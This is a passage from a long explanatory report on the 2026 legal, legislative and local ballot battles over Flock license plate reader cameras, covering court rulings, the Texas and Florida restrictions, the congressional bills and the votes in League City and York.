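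Most of the rulings also came before June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. The Court held that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain location data through a geofence request, which asks a technology company which phones were near a crime. Civil rights lawyers told Ludwig (2026) that the decision could help people fighting plate readers.

On October 1, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, relied on it in *United States v. Kyle*. Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, had noticed Melisa Kyle's California plate and searched Flock's national database for her car. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. Alaniz stopped Kyle, asked about her travels and found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car. Hill excluded the drugs from evidence because the deputy had searched Flock without a warrant.

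Accounts differ on what prompted the search. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Alaniz saw Kyle change lanes without signaling before the search. *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (Reason, 2026) says Alaniz had not yet seen any violation when he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons.

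Hill accepted that Flock's cameras reveal less than a phone does, but she objected that police can passively record people's whereabouts over a long period and then use the record "for any purpose whenever convenient". She was considering an actual search that crossed state lines and had little reason behind it, and she could rely on *Chatrie*, which Davis could not. Kyle's fifty sightings in a month, fewer than two a day, were less frequent than those Davis saw in Norfolk, so a denser record does not explain why the two judges disagreed.

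Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that no court had previously required a warrant for any plate reader search, but the state judge in Norfolk had done so two years earlier. Flock said that Hill's ruling went against "the overwhelming weight of authority" and that it expected a higher court to overturn it.

A federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning in late November. A defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had cited *Kyle* in trying to exclude Flock evidence. Lewis found that the cameras provide only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" and said judges should not speculate about what Flock may be able to do later (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Hill had compared the spread of plate readers to a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis's objection to speculation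 is a fair response to that comparison, but less so to the month of sightings that Alaniz already had.

### Appeals and state constitutions

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, filing Soyfer and Frommer's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) on April 13. The ACLU and the EFF filed a brief a week later about how much location data the cameras collect, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. The appeal was still pending in October. The Supreme Court has also sent *Chatrie* back to the Fourth Circuit, which was scheduling arguments that month, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). The court will therefore have to consider how *Chatrie* applies to phone location data at about the same time as it considers the Norfolk cameras.

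Other federal appeals courts have similar cases. Calabrese's ruling is before the Sixth Circuit, where the EFF and the ACLU are asking for a warrant requirement (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). A Chicago appeals court was due to hear a challenge to Illinois's plate readers in September (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*). In the Eleventh Circuit, *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Georgia and 15 Other States* (Carr, Thompson and Young, 2026) supports the government in an earlier case of Lewis's. The Supreme Court is more likely to take up the question if these courts disagree with one another or with the Fifth Circuit.

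A rule like Hill's would probably not affect hot list alerts, which tell police where a wanted car is now. It would mainly restrict searches through weeks of past scans. Experts told Smalley that this would make the system much less valuable to police. Detectives often search past scans to find a suspect, and may not yet have the evidence needed for a warrant.

Opponents have also turned to state constitutions, which can protect more privacy than the federal one, but have had little success so far. The day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a suit claiming that San Jose's cameras violate the state constitution, Reason reported. Soyfer, Frommer and colleagues represent three plaintiffs in a separate San Jose case in federal court. The state ruling does not bind that court on the Fourth Amendment. A Washington State appeals court found a comparison of Flock's photographs with phone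 or GPS tracking "uncompelling", according to Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*. Harper's *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* (2026) describes a legal group's suit against Wichita, Kansas, under the state constitution.

While the Fourth Circuit case is pending, some opponents in Norfolk are pressing the city to cancel its contract. They held a rally in October, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026).

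## Texas and Florida: state governments restrict the cameras

Two Republican governors restricted the cameras by executive action while judges were still deciding whether police need a warrant to use them. On August 28, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott's office confirmed that he had told state agencies to stop paying for Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida barred license plate readers from its state highways. Until then, most decisions to drop the cameras had come from city councils and county boards, which could end only their own contracts.

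### What led to the Texas order

The best-known search by a Texas agency took place more than a year earlier, on May 9, 2025, when an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, south of Fort Worth, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for one woman. 404 Media reported that month that the officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Sheriff Adam King said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock called the coverage misleading and said deputies had been looking for a missing person, not a suspect.

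In October 2025 the EFF published records that contradicted much of this. The lead detective had sworn in an affidavit that deputies were conducting a death investigation after a report of an abortion. They had collected evidence of the abortion from the woman's partner and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, but were told that state law did not allow it. Deputies can worry about a woman's health while investigating her, so King's account may be partly true. But the affidavit makes Flock's claim that she was never under criminal investigation very hard to believe.

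Abbott gave other reasons when he acted 15 months later. By then, cases were coming out in Texas every few days. In Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, resident Sam Aly filed a public records request about the city's cameras. The records showed that hundreds of outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). City manager James Hartshorn had staff cover the lenses and shut the system down before the council met. On August 25, the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

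As in Mountain View, most of those searches probably had nothing to do with the city. The Texas state police cameras, which were also open to agencies nationwide, received about 615,000 searches in June 2026. At that rate, a city's cameras would receive 1.6 million searches in under three months. Still, Pflugerville residents had learned that police across the country could look up their cars.

A day before the Pflugerville vote, a grand jury in Lufkin, in East Texas, indicted a police officer on 100 felony counts of misusing official information. The officer allegedly used Flock's cameras to watch 11 people for more than a year, running more than 10,000 searches, an average of over 900 per person. At least six Texas police departments and sheriff's offices announced that month that officers had been put on leave, were under investigation or had been charged, according to The Texas Tribune.

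The Texas Tribune was also about to publish an investigation that found a small state agency, the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, had committed at least $30 million to more than 3,000 Flock cameras. The money came from $1 a year that the Texas legislature unanimously added to the cost of car insurance in 2023 to combat the theft of catalytic converters, the exhaust parts that thieves sell for their metals. About 2,000 of the cameras were for local police, and almost 1,200 were for the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police. The true total is probably higher, since 124 of the authority's grants have no clear public record of what the police bought.

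The legislators who sponsored the fee said nobody had mentioned cameras when they debated it. Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican who voted for it, said he would not have done so if he had known "some bureaucrat was going to redirect the money to Flock cameras". The authority had asked police how to spend the money, and plate readers were by far their first choice. Its chair, Miguel Rodriguez, reasonably argued that a vehicle is often the only lead in catalytic converter thefts, because they are quick and few people see them. The authority reported that 62,000 plate reader searches in 2025 led police to clear about 1,660 such cases, or one for every 37 searches.

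Police also used the cameras for many other purposes. A Dallas sergeant told the authority's board that his department had worked with the Department of Homeland Security to find a man wanted for making cocaine. Officers built a "pattern of life assessment" from the cameras he regularly passed. The drivers suing Norfolk say the cameras make something similar possible.

The fee helped the network grow. In December 2023 Flock told the authority that it had about 7,500 cameras in Texas, and by August 2026 DeFlock volunteers had mapped about 13,000. If the two counts are comparable, cameras paid for with the fee could account for about half of the growth. Councils that get these cameras free through grants have little reason to ask whether they are worth the price. In Cibolo, a city of 36,000 near San Antonio, one grant raised the number of Flock cameras from 11 to 52. Grants paid for all 150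 cameras in El Paso and all 165 in Laredo, where Rodriguez is the police chief.

### What Abbott's order stops

Abbott gave the order on the night of August 27, after the Tribune had asked his office several times about its findings. He had appointed most of the authority's board. That week his Democratic opponent in the November election, Gina Hinojosa, had released an advertisement blaming him for the spread of the cameras. On August 28 he cited the Lufkin case in a radio interview and called the problem "easily containable, easily controllable". The misuse was real, but the timing suggests that the coming article and the campaign also influenced the order.

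The order bars state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras or letting local police use state grants for them. It does not require anyone to take a camera down. A city can keep its cameras if it uses its own money or a federal grant, and Abbott said it would "be up to city officials themselves to unplug the Flock cameras". His spokesperson's announcement mentioned only Flock, so a police department might still be able to spend a state grant on plate readers from Axon or Motorola.

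A second restriction covers every manufacturer. At Abbott's direction, the Texas Department of Transportation stopped issuing permits for plate readers along state roads and suspended permits for cameras not yet installed. The pause began on September 8, according to a police chief quoted in The Texas Tribune's *Texas freezes installation of Flock cameras along state roads* (2026). Cameras already installed along state roads may stay.

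The loss of state funding led cities to shut down cameras that no council had voted to remove. Dallas police said they would cancel 321 state-funded cameras on September 15 "to ensure compliance with the Governor's directive", according to the Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding*. El Paso said it would stop using all 150 of its cameras. Police in Killeen, which has 76 grant-funded cameras, were still waiting for guidance in early September. The authority had accepted more than $10.9 million in local grants for Flock cameras and software in 2027, The Texas Tribune reported, so many more departments had to find other funding or do without.

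The order did less for Texans who objected to the state's own surveillance than for those who objected to their city's, because the state police kept their cameras. The state police had installed at least 940 by early September and said they would pause new installations but continue using the existing cameras. They did not explain how they would pay Flock's recurring fees without state money.

These state cameras were partly meant for places that had rejected Flock. At a meeting in April, Rodriguez suggested that the state police put cameras on state land inside those places and said of the local authorities, "there's nothing that they can tell us". Austin, for example, had ended its Flock contract, but under this plan drivers there could still pass Flock cameras on state roads. The pause on permits stops new cameras of this kind for now.

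After the Tribune's questions, the state police also said they would limit all searches of their cameras to agencies with signed agreements, a change that may matter as much for privacy. In July they had said that this was already the rule and that 206 Texas agencies had agreements. The June search log, however, listed 3,075 agencies, 2,679 of them from other states. For 111 searches, agencies gave reasons that mentioned immigration enforcement, including "ICE deportation warrant". The state police explained that agencies without an agreement could search only for a full plate number, which is how Flock's national lookup works. If the list stays at 206, more than nine in ten of the agencies that searched in June will lose access.

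Abbott has not said how long his restrictions will last, according to *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026). He could lift them without asking the legislature, which next meets in 2027. *Lawmakers propose banning Flock camera grants by Texas agency* (Runnels, 2026) reports that Carol Alvarado, the Democratic state senator who wrote the 2023 insurance fee bill, has filed a bill to ban the authority's plate reader grants. In August she had said she had no plans to do so. The week Alvarado filed hers, legislators filed three other bills that would ban the cameras or require warrants, according to a summary of that article, *Texas Democrats File Bill to Ban State Flock Camera Grants* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

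### Florida's ban on state highways

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected to the recording itself. He said that if someone wants to drive to Buc-ee's, a chain of giant gas stations, "it's really none of the government's damn business". He warned of a "digital AI surveillance state" that tracks everything people do. Better supervision could address Abbott's main complaint, that some officers abused the system, but not DeSantis's, because supervised cameras would still record people's trips.

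On August 31 the Florida Department of Transportation barred all plate readers from state highways, whoever makes them, according to The Record. The ban goes further than the Texas order because it applies to cameras already installed, however police paid for them. It doesn't cover city and county streets, where a camera can record much of the same trip, although DeSantis's argument would justify a ban there too.

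In the days after DeSantis spoke, several sheriffs went further than they had to and terminated their Flock contracts. Many of them stopped using the cameras everywhere, not just on highways. Losing the highway cameras may have made the rest less useful, since police often want to know which way a car left the county. Florida's sheriffs are also elected, and many probably did not want to defend the cameras against a popular governor of their own party.

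Officials can't enforce a ban like this unless they know where the cameras are. Officials in St. Lucie County, on Florida's Atlantic coast, discovered 14 Flock cameras for which they had issued no permits, according to *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026).

In *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026), the EFF called the two states' decisions "a big blow" to plate reader networks. The decisions were also unusually quick. A governor can issue such an order overnight, while a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law. But the next governor can withdraw the order just as quickly.

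### How state laws limit plate readers

New Hampshire has one of the strictest laws. Its police must purge a scan within three minutes unless an exception applies, such as the scan leading to an arrest or a citation. A plate reader can still check passing cars against a hot list within seconds, but it builds up no searchable history. Under such a law, Michael Steffman, the Georgia police chief accused of stalking, could not have looked up where his former girlfriend had been the day before, and a detective could not search for a gray sedan the morning after a burglary.

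Virginia and Washington State allow plate data to be kept for 21 days. A seven-day limit, which is Flock's default, would remove two thirds of Norfolk's records on the two drivers who sued the city, leaving about 14 to 21 dated locations. A limit of one to three weeks keeps police from reconstructing a driver's movements from months earlier, but it does little to stop an officer from looking up a former partner every night.

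Washington's law, Senate Bill 6002, took effect this year and also restricts the purposes of a search. Police may use plate readers to investigate felonies, gross misdemeanors and stolen vehicles, and to find people who are missing, in danger or wanted on a warrant, according to Ban The Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). The list does not include ordinary traffic offenses. In Texas, more than 58,000 of the June searches of the state police cameras, over 9 percent, were for traffic infractions such as running a stop sign. The Washington bill's January version also barred the use of data collected near health care providers, immigration facilities and protests, and required police to register their systems with the attorney general, according to SlashGear's *This US State Wants To Put A Leash On License Plate Camera*.

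Critics of the Washington law say that 21 days is too long and the list of permitted purposes is too broad. Whether a search fits the list also depends on what officers say they are doing. The law allows searches for missing people, which is how Flock described the Johnson County search.

Limits on sharing can also fail. That search covered cameras in Mount Prospect, Illinois, although state law already prohibited this. *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage* (Cox, 2026) reports that Flock later stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, as it did in California and Virginia. The ban became much more effective once the software enforced it, but it doesn't stop local officers from misusing local cameras.

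Virginia's law requires police departments to audit their use of plate readers regularly, but an audit can miss searches by outside agencies, as Mountain View's did. Tempe, Arizona, audited its system every month and found no misuse, but it still turned its cameras off on August 26 and said it would not look for another supplier. "The risk of misuse is too great," said Mayor Corey Woods, who also acknowledged that the cameras had helped the police.

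Georgia and several other states make misuse of a plate reader a specific crime. Prosecutors can sometimes bring charges without such a law, as in the Lufkin indictment, which used a general law on official information. But the Idaho sheriff who had looked up his wife's car avoided charges, probably partly because the state had no such law. A separate offense may also deter some officers, but it can't help a victim who never finds out about the searches.

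Virginia's 2025 law combines most of these rules, including the 21-day limit, a list of permitted purposes, limits on sharing, audits and a criminal penalty for misuse. Each rule deals with a different problem. An audit can catch an officer who searches for an ex every night, and a sharing limit can keep data from an out-of-state agency whose conduct a local supervisor would never see. But the law does not require a warrant for an ordinary search, so it does not address the central complaint in the Norfolk lawsuit.

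Other states may also restrict the cameras. In Michigan, Republican state senator Jim Runestad introduced legislation to restrict police use of the readers and called round-the-clock collection of data on ordinary people "a drastic overreach", according to Michigan Public's *Bipartisan push grows for stricter rules on license plate reader cameras* (2026). City & State's *Flock blockers* (2026) reports that Dan Laughlin, a Republican in Pennsylvania, proposed banning plate readers, while some of his colleagues preferred to limit how police use them.

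### Why Hawley and Sanders both object

No federal law deals specifically with police use of plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2026). Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, have done the most of any senators to change that. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hawley opened an investigation into Flock on August 26, the day Tempe turned off its cameras, and that Sanders promised a bill against the company a few hours later.

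Hawley objects that Congress never set any limits. "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," he wrote to Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock* (2026), he compared the cameras to the writs of assistance, which let British customs officers in colonial Boston search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. The lawyer James Otis, who fought the writs in court in 1761, accepted that officers sometimes had to search but objected to a power without rules. Similarly, Hawley wants police to keep using the cameras to find stolen cars and missing children, but under rules written by Congress rather than by a company.

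In the article, Hawley also repeated a common error by linking Flock to the 161 mistaken alerts in Los Angeles. Those alerts came from Axon's cameras, which supports Hawley's broader point that the rules should apply to every company.

Sanders objects to the business as well as the police power. He described a country in which "a handful of AI oligarchs" profit by helping the government track everyone, and said Flock had installed its cameras without people's consent. Chad Marlow of the ACLU made a similar argument before Hawley's subcommittee on September 23. *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026) attributes the recent growth of plate readers to artificial intelligence and to venture capital investors, who can earn the returns they want only if camera companies install more cameras and share more data.

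The two senators have different fears, but both object that the cameras record people who aren't suspected of anything. That is why the issue doesn't divide the parties in the usual way. A conservative who distrusts federal agents and a progressive who distrusts immigration agents and technology companies can both oppose the same camera. At the September hearing, senators of both parties said the network might violate constitutional rights, according to News From The States' *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say* (2026).

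One witness was Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman who had spent 13 days in jail, more than three of them in solitary confinement. Investigators had searched Flock's network for a type of car seen at a crime and arrested her because she owned one. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. As in the arrest of Hugo Parra in San Diego, the cameras had not misread a plate.

Hawley also cited a new map by security researcher Joshua Michael that shows more than 170,000 Flock cameras in use. Flock says it has 120,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, volunteers had mapped over 137,000 plate readers of all makes by the end of August, more than 80 percent of them Flock's. That comes to at least 110,000 Flock cameras, close to the company's figure, but volunteers have probably not found them all.

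### The bills in Congress

Hawley introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30. It would require written approval before each search, regular audits by supervisors and deletion of data after ten days, with an exception for active investigations. It would also ban facial recognition on plate reader networks and stop companies and local governments from selling or sharing the data with anyone outside government. The approval rule is probably the strongest of these provisions, and it resembles the one the Albany County sheriff adopted.

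The bill could also make misuse harder to find. According to Smalley's article on the bills, it would exempt driver data from public records requests. Exempting the scans makes sense, since otherwise a stalker could ask the city for them. But if a similar exemption had covered search logs in Pflugerville and Mountain View, residents could not have made the discoveries they made there.

On October 2, Sanders, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez unveiled the Ban Flock Act. It would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers of any make and "block federal funding from state and local governments that use this technology", according to Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026). Scripps News' *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (2026) reported that the bill would also keep federal agencies from accessing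 plate reader data that others collect, and let people sue the federal government if its use of plate readers violates their rights.

Under the bill, as its sponsors describe it, a town would lose federal funding for using the cameras, even if it bought them with its own money. Despite its name, the bill would not outlaw those cameras. The effect would depend on which funds a town could lose. A small suburb that gets little federal money might keep its cameras and accept the loss, while a large city that gets federal housing and transit money would almost have to give them up.

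The Constitution also limits the conditions Congress can attach to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of federal highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money. If the Ban Flock Act cut off a state's federal money for unrelated programs, the state could challenge it on similar grounds.

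A House bill by two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, more directly targets spending on cameras. Their Flock-Off Act would prohibit using federal funds to buy, install or run plate readers and biometric surveillance cameras. Federally funded cameras would have to be removed or turned off within 180 days, with exceptions for border security and toll collection, according to Police1. In a statement released by Burlison, Massie said federal taxpayers should not have to "fund the surveillance state". If Abbott is right that most of the money for Texas cities' cameras comes from the federal government, the bill could remove more cameras there than his order did.

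In May, two other members of Congress, Republican Scott Perry and Democrat Chuy García, proposed an amendment to a highway bill that would have banned plate readers for any purpose except tolls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and more than 40 other groups supported it. In July, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring federal agencies to get a warrant before using Flock's data. The requirement would have covered the federal pilot programs of 2025, but not searches that a sheriff's deputy ran as a favor to federal agents.

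Marlow welcomed the interest from both parties but told Smalley that only a ban would keep people fully safe from plate readers. Hawley does not want a ban, and the sponsors of the Ban Flock Act would have to win over senators who want police to keep the cameras. In early October it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for any of the bills before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

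## League City, Texas: residents vote on the cameras

Governor Abbott's order left Texas cities to decide whether to take their cameras down, and League City put the question to its residents. On November 3, 2026, this Houston suburb of 120,000 people became the first city in Texas to vote on Flock's cameras. Residents rejected them by 25,436 votes to 21,673, about 54 percent to 46, according to the unofficial count in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026). The count was complete for Galveston County, where most of the city lies, but not for Harris County.

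### How the question reached the ballot

Mayor Nick Long announced the plan on August 7 (ABC13 Houston, *League City voters could soon decide future fate of Flock cameras*, 2026). He said feedback from concerned residents had prompted it (Community Impact, *League City voters could decide whether Flock cameras are used*, 2026). The council approved the ballot question four days after the announcement. FOX 26 Houston's *League City Councilmembers unanimously vote to allow voters to decide* gives the vote as 7 to 0, but 6 to 1 is more likely because Atkins (2026), in *League City council puts Flock license plate readers on November ballot*, names Chad Tressler as the member who voted no.

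The city's first draft of the question did not describe the vote as advisory. At the meeting, council members made clear that the result would not bind them. Council member Tom Crews, who was running against Long for mayor, had asked whether the vote would be binding or advisory. A reporter asked Long whether the change took some power away from voters. "I think that's probably fair," Long said, but added that residents could vote out officials who ignored a clear result.

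On the final ballot, residents voted on whether the police should "continue using automated license plate reader cameras at fixed locations on public roadways". The wording did not mention Flock, so the city could not easily satisfy the voters by switching to Axon, as Denver did. It also did not cover plate readers in patrol cars or cameras owned by businesses and homeowner associations. Voters had no option to keep the cameras but shorten the retention period or share data with fewer outside agencies, so the result doesn't show how many opponents would have accepted stricter rules.

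The police told residents that their 55 cameras had played a role in 305 criminal investigations over the past year, or five or six per camera. That figure does not show how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway. League City's officers used the system about 200 times a month, while more than 400 agencies had access to its records. At the August meeting, one speaker called the cameras "essential to solving crimes", and another objected to "a massive collection of private data". Before the vote, Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki credited the company with "a real impact on crime in League City".

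Long didn't campaign for either side. He told the council that the cameras "definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns," and cited the recovery of a missing 15-year-old as an example of their value. He said he saw residents of all political views on both sides. Many who voted no may have agreed that the cameras work but still not wanted them.

### Why an advisory vote had effect

In August, Long expected that a vote against the cameras would lead to "a negotiation with Flock" over removing them, and said the city would pay contract costs if it had to. On October 13, the council unanimously passed a resolution to remove or cover the city's cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no" vote. "There's no second vote needed," Long said at the meeting, according to Runnels.

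League City covered its cameras, which let it avoid the wait that Verona and Evanston had gone through. A city can put a bag over a lens before settling its bill with Flock, though it may still owe the company money for the camera.

The day after the election, League City was "moving to pull the plug" on the cameras, according to *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026). Texas cities normally certify a November election within two weeks, so the deadline probably passed around November 20. Whether workers have covered all 55 cameras is unconfirmed.

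### York, Maine, and the other votes

York, a coastal town in Maine, had only four Flock cameras. Residents petitioned to remove them, and the Select Board, the town's elected governing body, held a public hearing. Residents worried mainly about privacy and where the data went, according to The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine*. The police said the cameras helped with criminal investigations and missing-person cases. The board put the question on the November 3 ballot, and the town covered its cameras until the vote.

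York's voters approved Article 5, which requires the town to shut down and remove its plate readers and to get voters' approval before it installs surveillance technology. The second requirement may matter more, because York's officials can no longer bring in cameras through a free trial or a contract just under a spending limit, as officials elsewhere have done. Voting on each new purchase is manageable for a town with four cameras but would be much harder for a city the size of Los Angeles.

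Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, wrote for the EFF that voters had decided "overwhelmingly" against the cameras. That is too strong for League City, where 1,882 voters switching sides would have reversed the result. DeFlock The USA's *When Voters Get a Say, Surveillance Tech Loses* (2026), a post on a campaign site, concludes that communities often say no when asked. Only two cities, League City and York, voted on Flock's cameras that day, and the cameras' supporters lost both votes. But both places voted because residents had already complained, and a town content with its cameras has little reason to hold a vote.

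Two more Texas cities, Kyle and Laredo, plan votes in May 2027. Laredo's vote will be a good test of how far the opposition reaches, because the city's police chief chairs the state authority that awards camera grants.

Arizonans also voted in November on a different kind of camera. With 61 percent support, they passed Proposition 319, which bans new cameras that photograph drivers to fine them, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras* (2026). Cities that already have such cameras must hold a local election to keep them. Mesa, which has 17 at intersections and nine in school zones, will probably vote in November 2027. The measure doesn't apply to plate readers that police use for investigations, and many people may have voted for it simply because they dislike tickets.

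### How residents organize

Most campaigns never reach a ballot and instead try to win a council vote. Residents usually start by locating the cameras, often with the volunteer map DeFlock. DeFlock The USA lists upcoming council meetings, keeps a collection of documents and connects people with local chapters. Watching council agendas is tedious but important, because a council can renew a contract on a consent agenda before opponents know about it.

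Records requests give a campaign local evidence, which a council can't dismiss as easily as a story about police in another state. In Pflugerville, the search logs that one resident requested led the council to end its contract. National groups file requests too. The ACLU of Maine's *License Plate Readers and Public Surveillance* names eight towns and cities that the group has asked for documents about Flock, including York, Auburn and Portland.

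The EFF advises campaigners to begin their case to the council with documented harms rather than technical details or abstract principles. Its examples include police searches that used discriminatory terms for Romani people and searches that monitored protesters. In Olympia, Washington, nearly 200 people rallied outside city hall on December 2, 2025, and the organizers answered the police department's claims point by point. The EFF says campaigns that did this won, but it took part in some of them, and its account covers only winning campaigns, so losing ones may have used the same approach.

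Vandals damaged the eight Flock cameras in Bandera, a small town in Texas. At a council meeting on March 24, 2026, residents asked about privacy, transparency, cost and oversight. The mayor pro tem, who stands in for the mayor, moved to "deactivate and remove" all the cameras immediately. But there was confusion about the agreement and the cost of canceling it, according to the Bandera Bulletin, and the meeting ended without a final vote. After months of debate, the council voted 3 to 2 to end the contract. 404 Media reported that a council member who supported the cameras responded by proposing a ban on cell phones, the internet and nearly all other technology.

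Residents in Bandera might have saved some of those months by working out the cost of leaving before the March meeting. Campaigns can avoid the problem by waiting until a contract is up for renewal, when a council can usually leave without paying a penalty. In Columbia, Missouri, the council voted 5 to 2 against renewing its contract in November 2026.

In some cities, residents who oppose the cameras have to persuade the mayor or elect a different one, even if the council agrees with them. In Binghamton, New York, the council could only urge the mayor to act. In Troy, New York, the Republican mayor declared a state of emergency to keep using the cameras, and the council sued.

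Petitions also differ in what they can achieve. More than 450 residents of Scarsdale, New York, signed one before the village ended its contract in August 2025, according to King (2025), writing for the Institute for Justice. The petition put pressure on the village but did not oblige it to act. Mayra Kirkendall-Rodriguez, who helped lead the effort, said that surveillance technology "should always be placed on municipal agendas".

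In Auburn, Maine, three Republican state legislators started a petition against the cameras in June 2026 and planned to have people collect signatures at the city's polling places on primary day, according to *State legislators start petition to ban Flock cameras* (Davis, 2026). News From The States reported that the campaign submitted more than 1,800 signatures and needed 1,568. Once the city verifies enough of them, the council must either ban the cameras or let residents vote. With 1,800 signatures, the petition would fail if the city rejected about 13 percent of them.

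The campaign in Maine is also moving to the state legislature. According to *Flock and Other ALPRs Threaten Maine's Freedom* (Crankshaw, 2026), the ACLU of Maine will back a bill in 2027 to ban plate readers from any manufacturer across the state. If it passes, opponents will no longer have to campaign town by town.

### Damage to the cameras

Some opponents have damaged cameras instead of campaigning against them. NPR found cases in at least 36 states. Brian Merchant had counted at least five in February 2026, but the two counts may not be comparable. Atkins reported that vandals had also damaged plate readers in the Houston area, where League City was preparing its vote.

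Vandalism meant to protect residents can cost them money, because Flock charges the town to replace a camera. It is also a crime, and it helps Flock portray all its critics as lawless, as Langley did in the 2025 email to customers. DeFlock The USA recommends public meetings, comment periods and records requests. In Pflugerville, these methods led to the removal of far more cameras than one person could have damaged in a night.

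### Whether the protests are "not organic"

Flock has called the protests against it "not organic", which suggests that national groups rather than residents are creating the opposition. Those groups do play a large part. In August 2026 the police chief of Fryeburg, a small town in Maine, said that his phone and email had not stopped buzzing all week over a plan involving Flock cameras. *This Maine town shows how Flock camera opposition has gone national* (O'Connor, 2026) presents the town as an example of a national movement, and many of the messages probably came from people who don't live there.

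Campaigners also share their methods. Shareable published *How to kick out Flock and organize to stop mass surveillance*, a guide by an organizer with FlockOff! Ithaca, which had persuaded two local governments in upstate New York to end their contracts. In Rhode Island, South Kingstown's council ended its contract about a year after approving it. The week before, the ACLU of Rhode Island (2026) had sent the council a letter about privacy. In Austin, more than 30 community groups, including one allied with the EFF, opposed renewal in 2025.

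This is coordination, but it doesn't make the local opposition fake. Outsiders can send a police chief many emails, but they can't validly sign a petition in Auburn or vote in League City, where more than 25,000 residents rejected the cameras by secret ballot. National groups may have persuaded some of these people, just as Flock and the police persuaded others.

Flock would have a better case if it claimed only that the crowds at council meetings exaggerate the opposition. At a Denver hearing, more than three times as many people signed up to speak against the Axon contract as for it. League City's voters were much more evenly divided. The cities differ in many ways, but people angry about the cameras are probably more willing to spend an evening at city hall than people satisfied with them. A council that judges opinion by its hearings could therefore overestimate the opposition and still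 be right that most residents want the cameras gone.

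## Oklahoma City: a renewed contract and the evidence on crime

On August 18, 2026, the Oklahoma City council voted 5 to 3 to keep 90 Flock cameras for another year. Nearly 30 residents and activists addressed the council, and none supported the renewal, according to *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (Frank, 2026). An organizer from the ACLU of Oklahoma brought 2,200 signed petitions. Mayor David Holt voted yes without giving a reason, and only one of the five in the majority, Todd Stone, argued for the cameras, according to *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Oklahoma City Free Press). Stone described how police had recovered his own stolen car.

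The cameras had lost some support since July 2025, when the council renewed the contract 6 to 2, according to Oklahoma City Free Press's *Flock camera contract renewal heads to City Council Tuesday*. James Cooper and JoBeth Hamon voted no both times. Camal Pennington had said in May that he would prefer a ban but might accept strict new rules. He voted no even though the council added new rules.

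The contract costs $270,000 a year, or $3,000 per camera, the same as in Denver. The police argued for renewing it by pointing to cases the cameras had helped with. The City of Oklahoma City's *Flock Safety license plate reader (LPR) usage in Oklahoma City* says the cameras "played a role in solving" 60 murders, 259 robberies and 402 aggravated assaults between 2023 and the day of the vote. It also lists 210 missing people and 1,280 recovered vehicles. Jarrett Freeman, an IT specialist who spoke against the renewal, asked how the police had solved such cases before 2023. The police did solve many such cases before then, so the list alone can't show how much the cameras helped.

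### The new rules

In March, Freeman had published police records, including an admission in a memo that the department had no "internal usage reporting" on the cameras. Flock's software logs every search, so Oklahoma City Free Press was probably wrong to conclude from this that nobody could trace a search to a particular officer. But it seems nobody in the department was regularly reading the log. Police have since disclosed two cases of misuse by officers. Hamon told the council that one officer had used the system for private purposes for perhaps five months, and that the department found out only because a resident complained.

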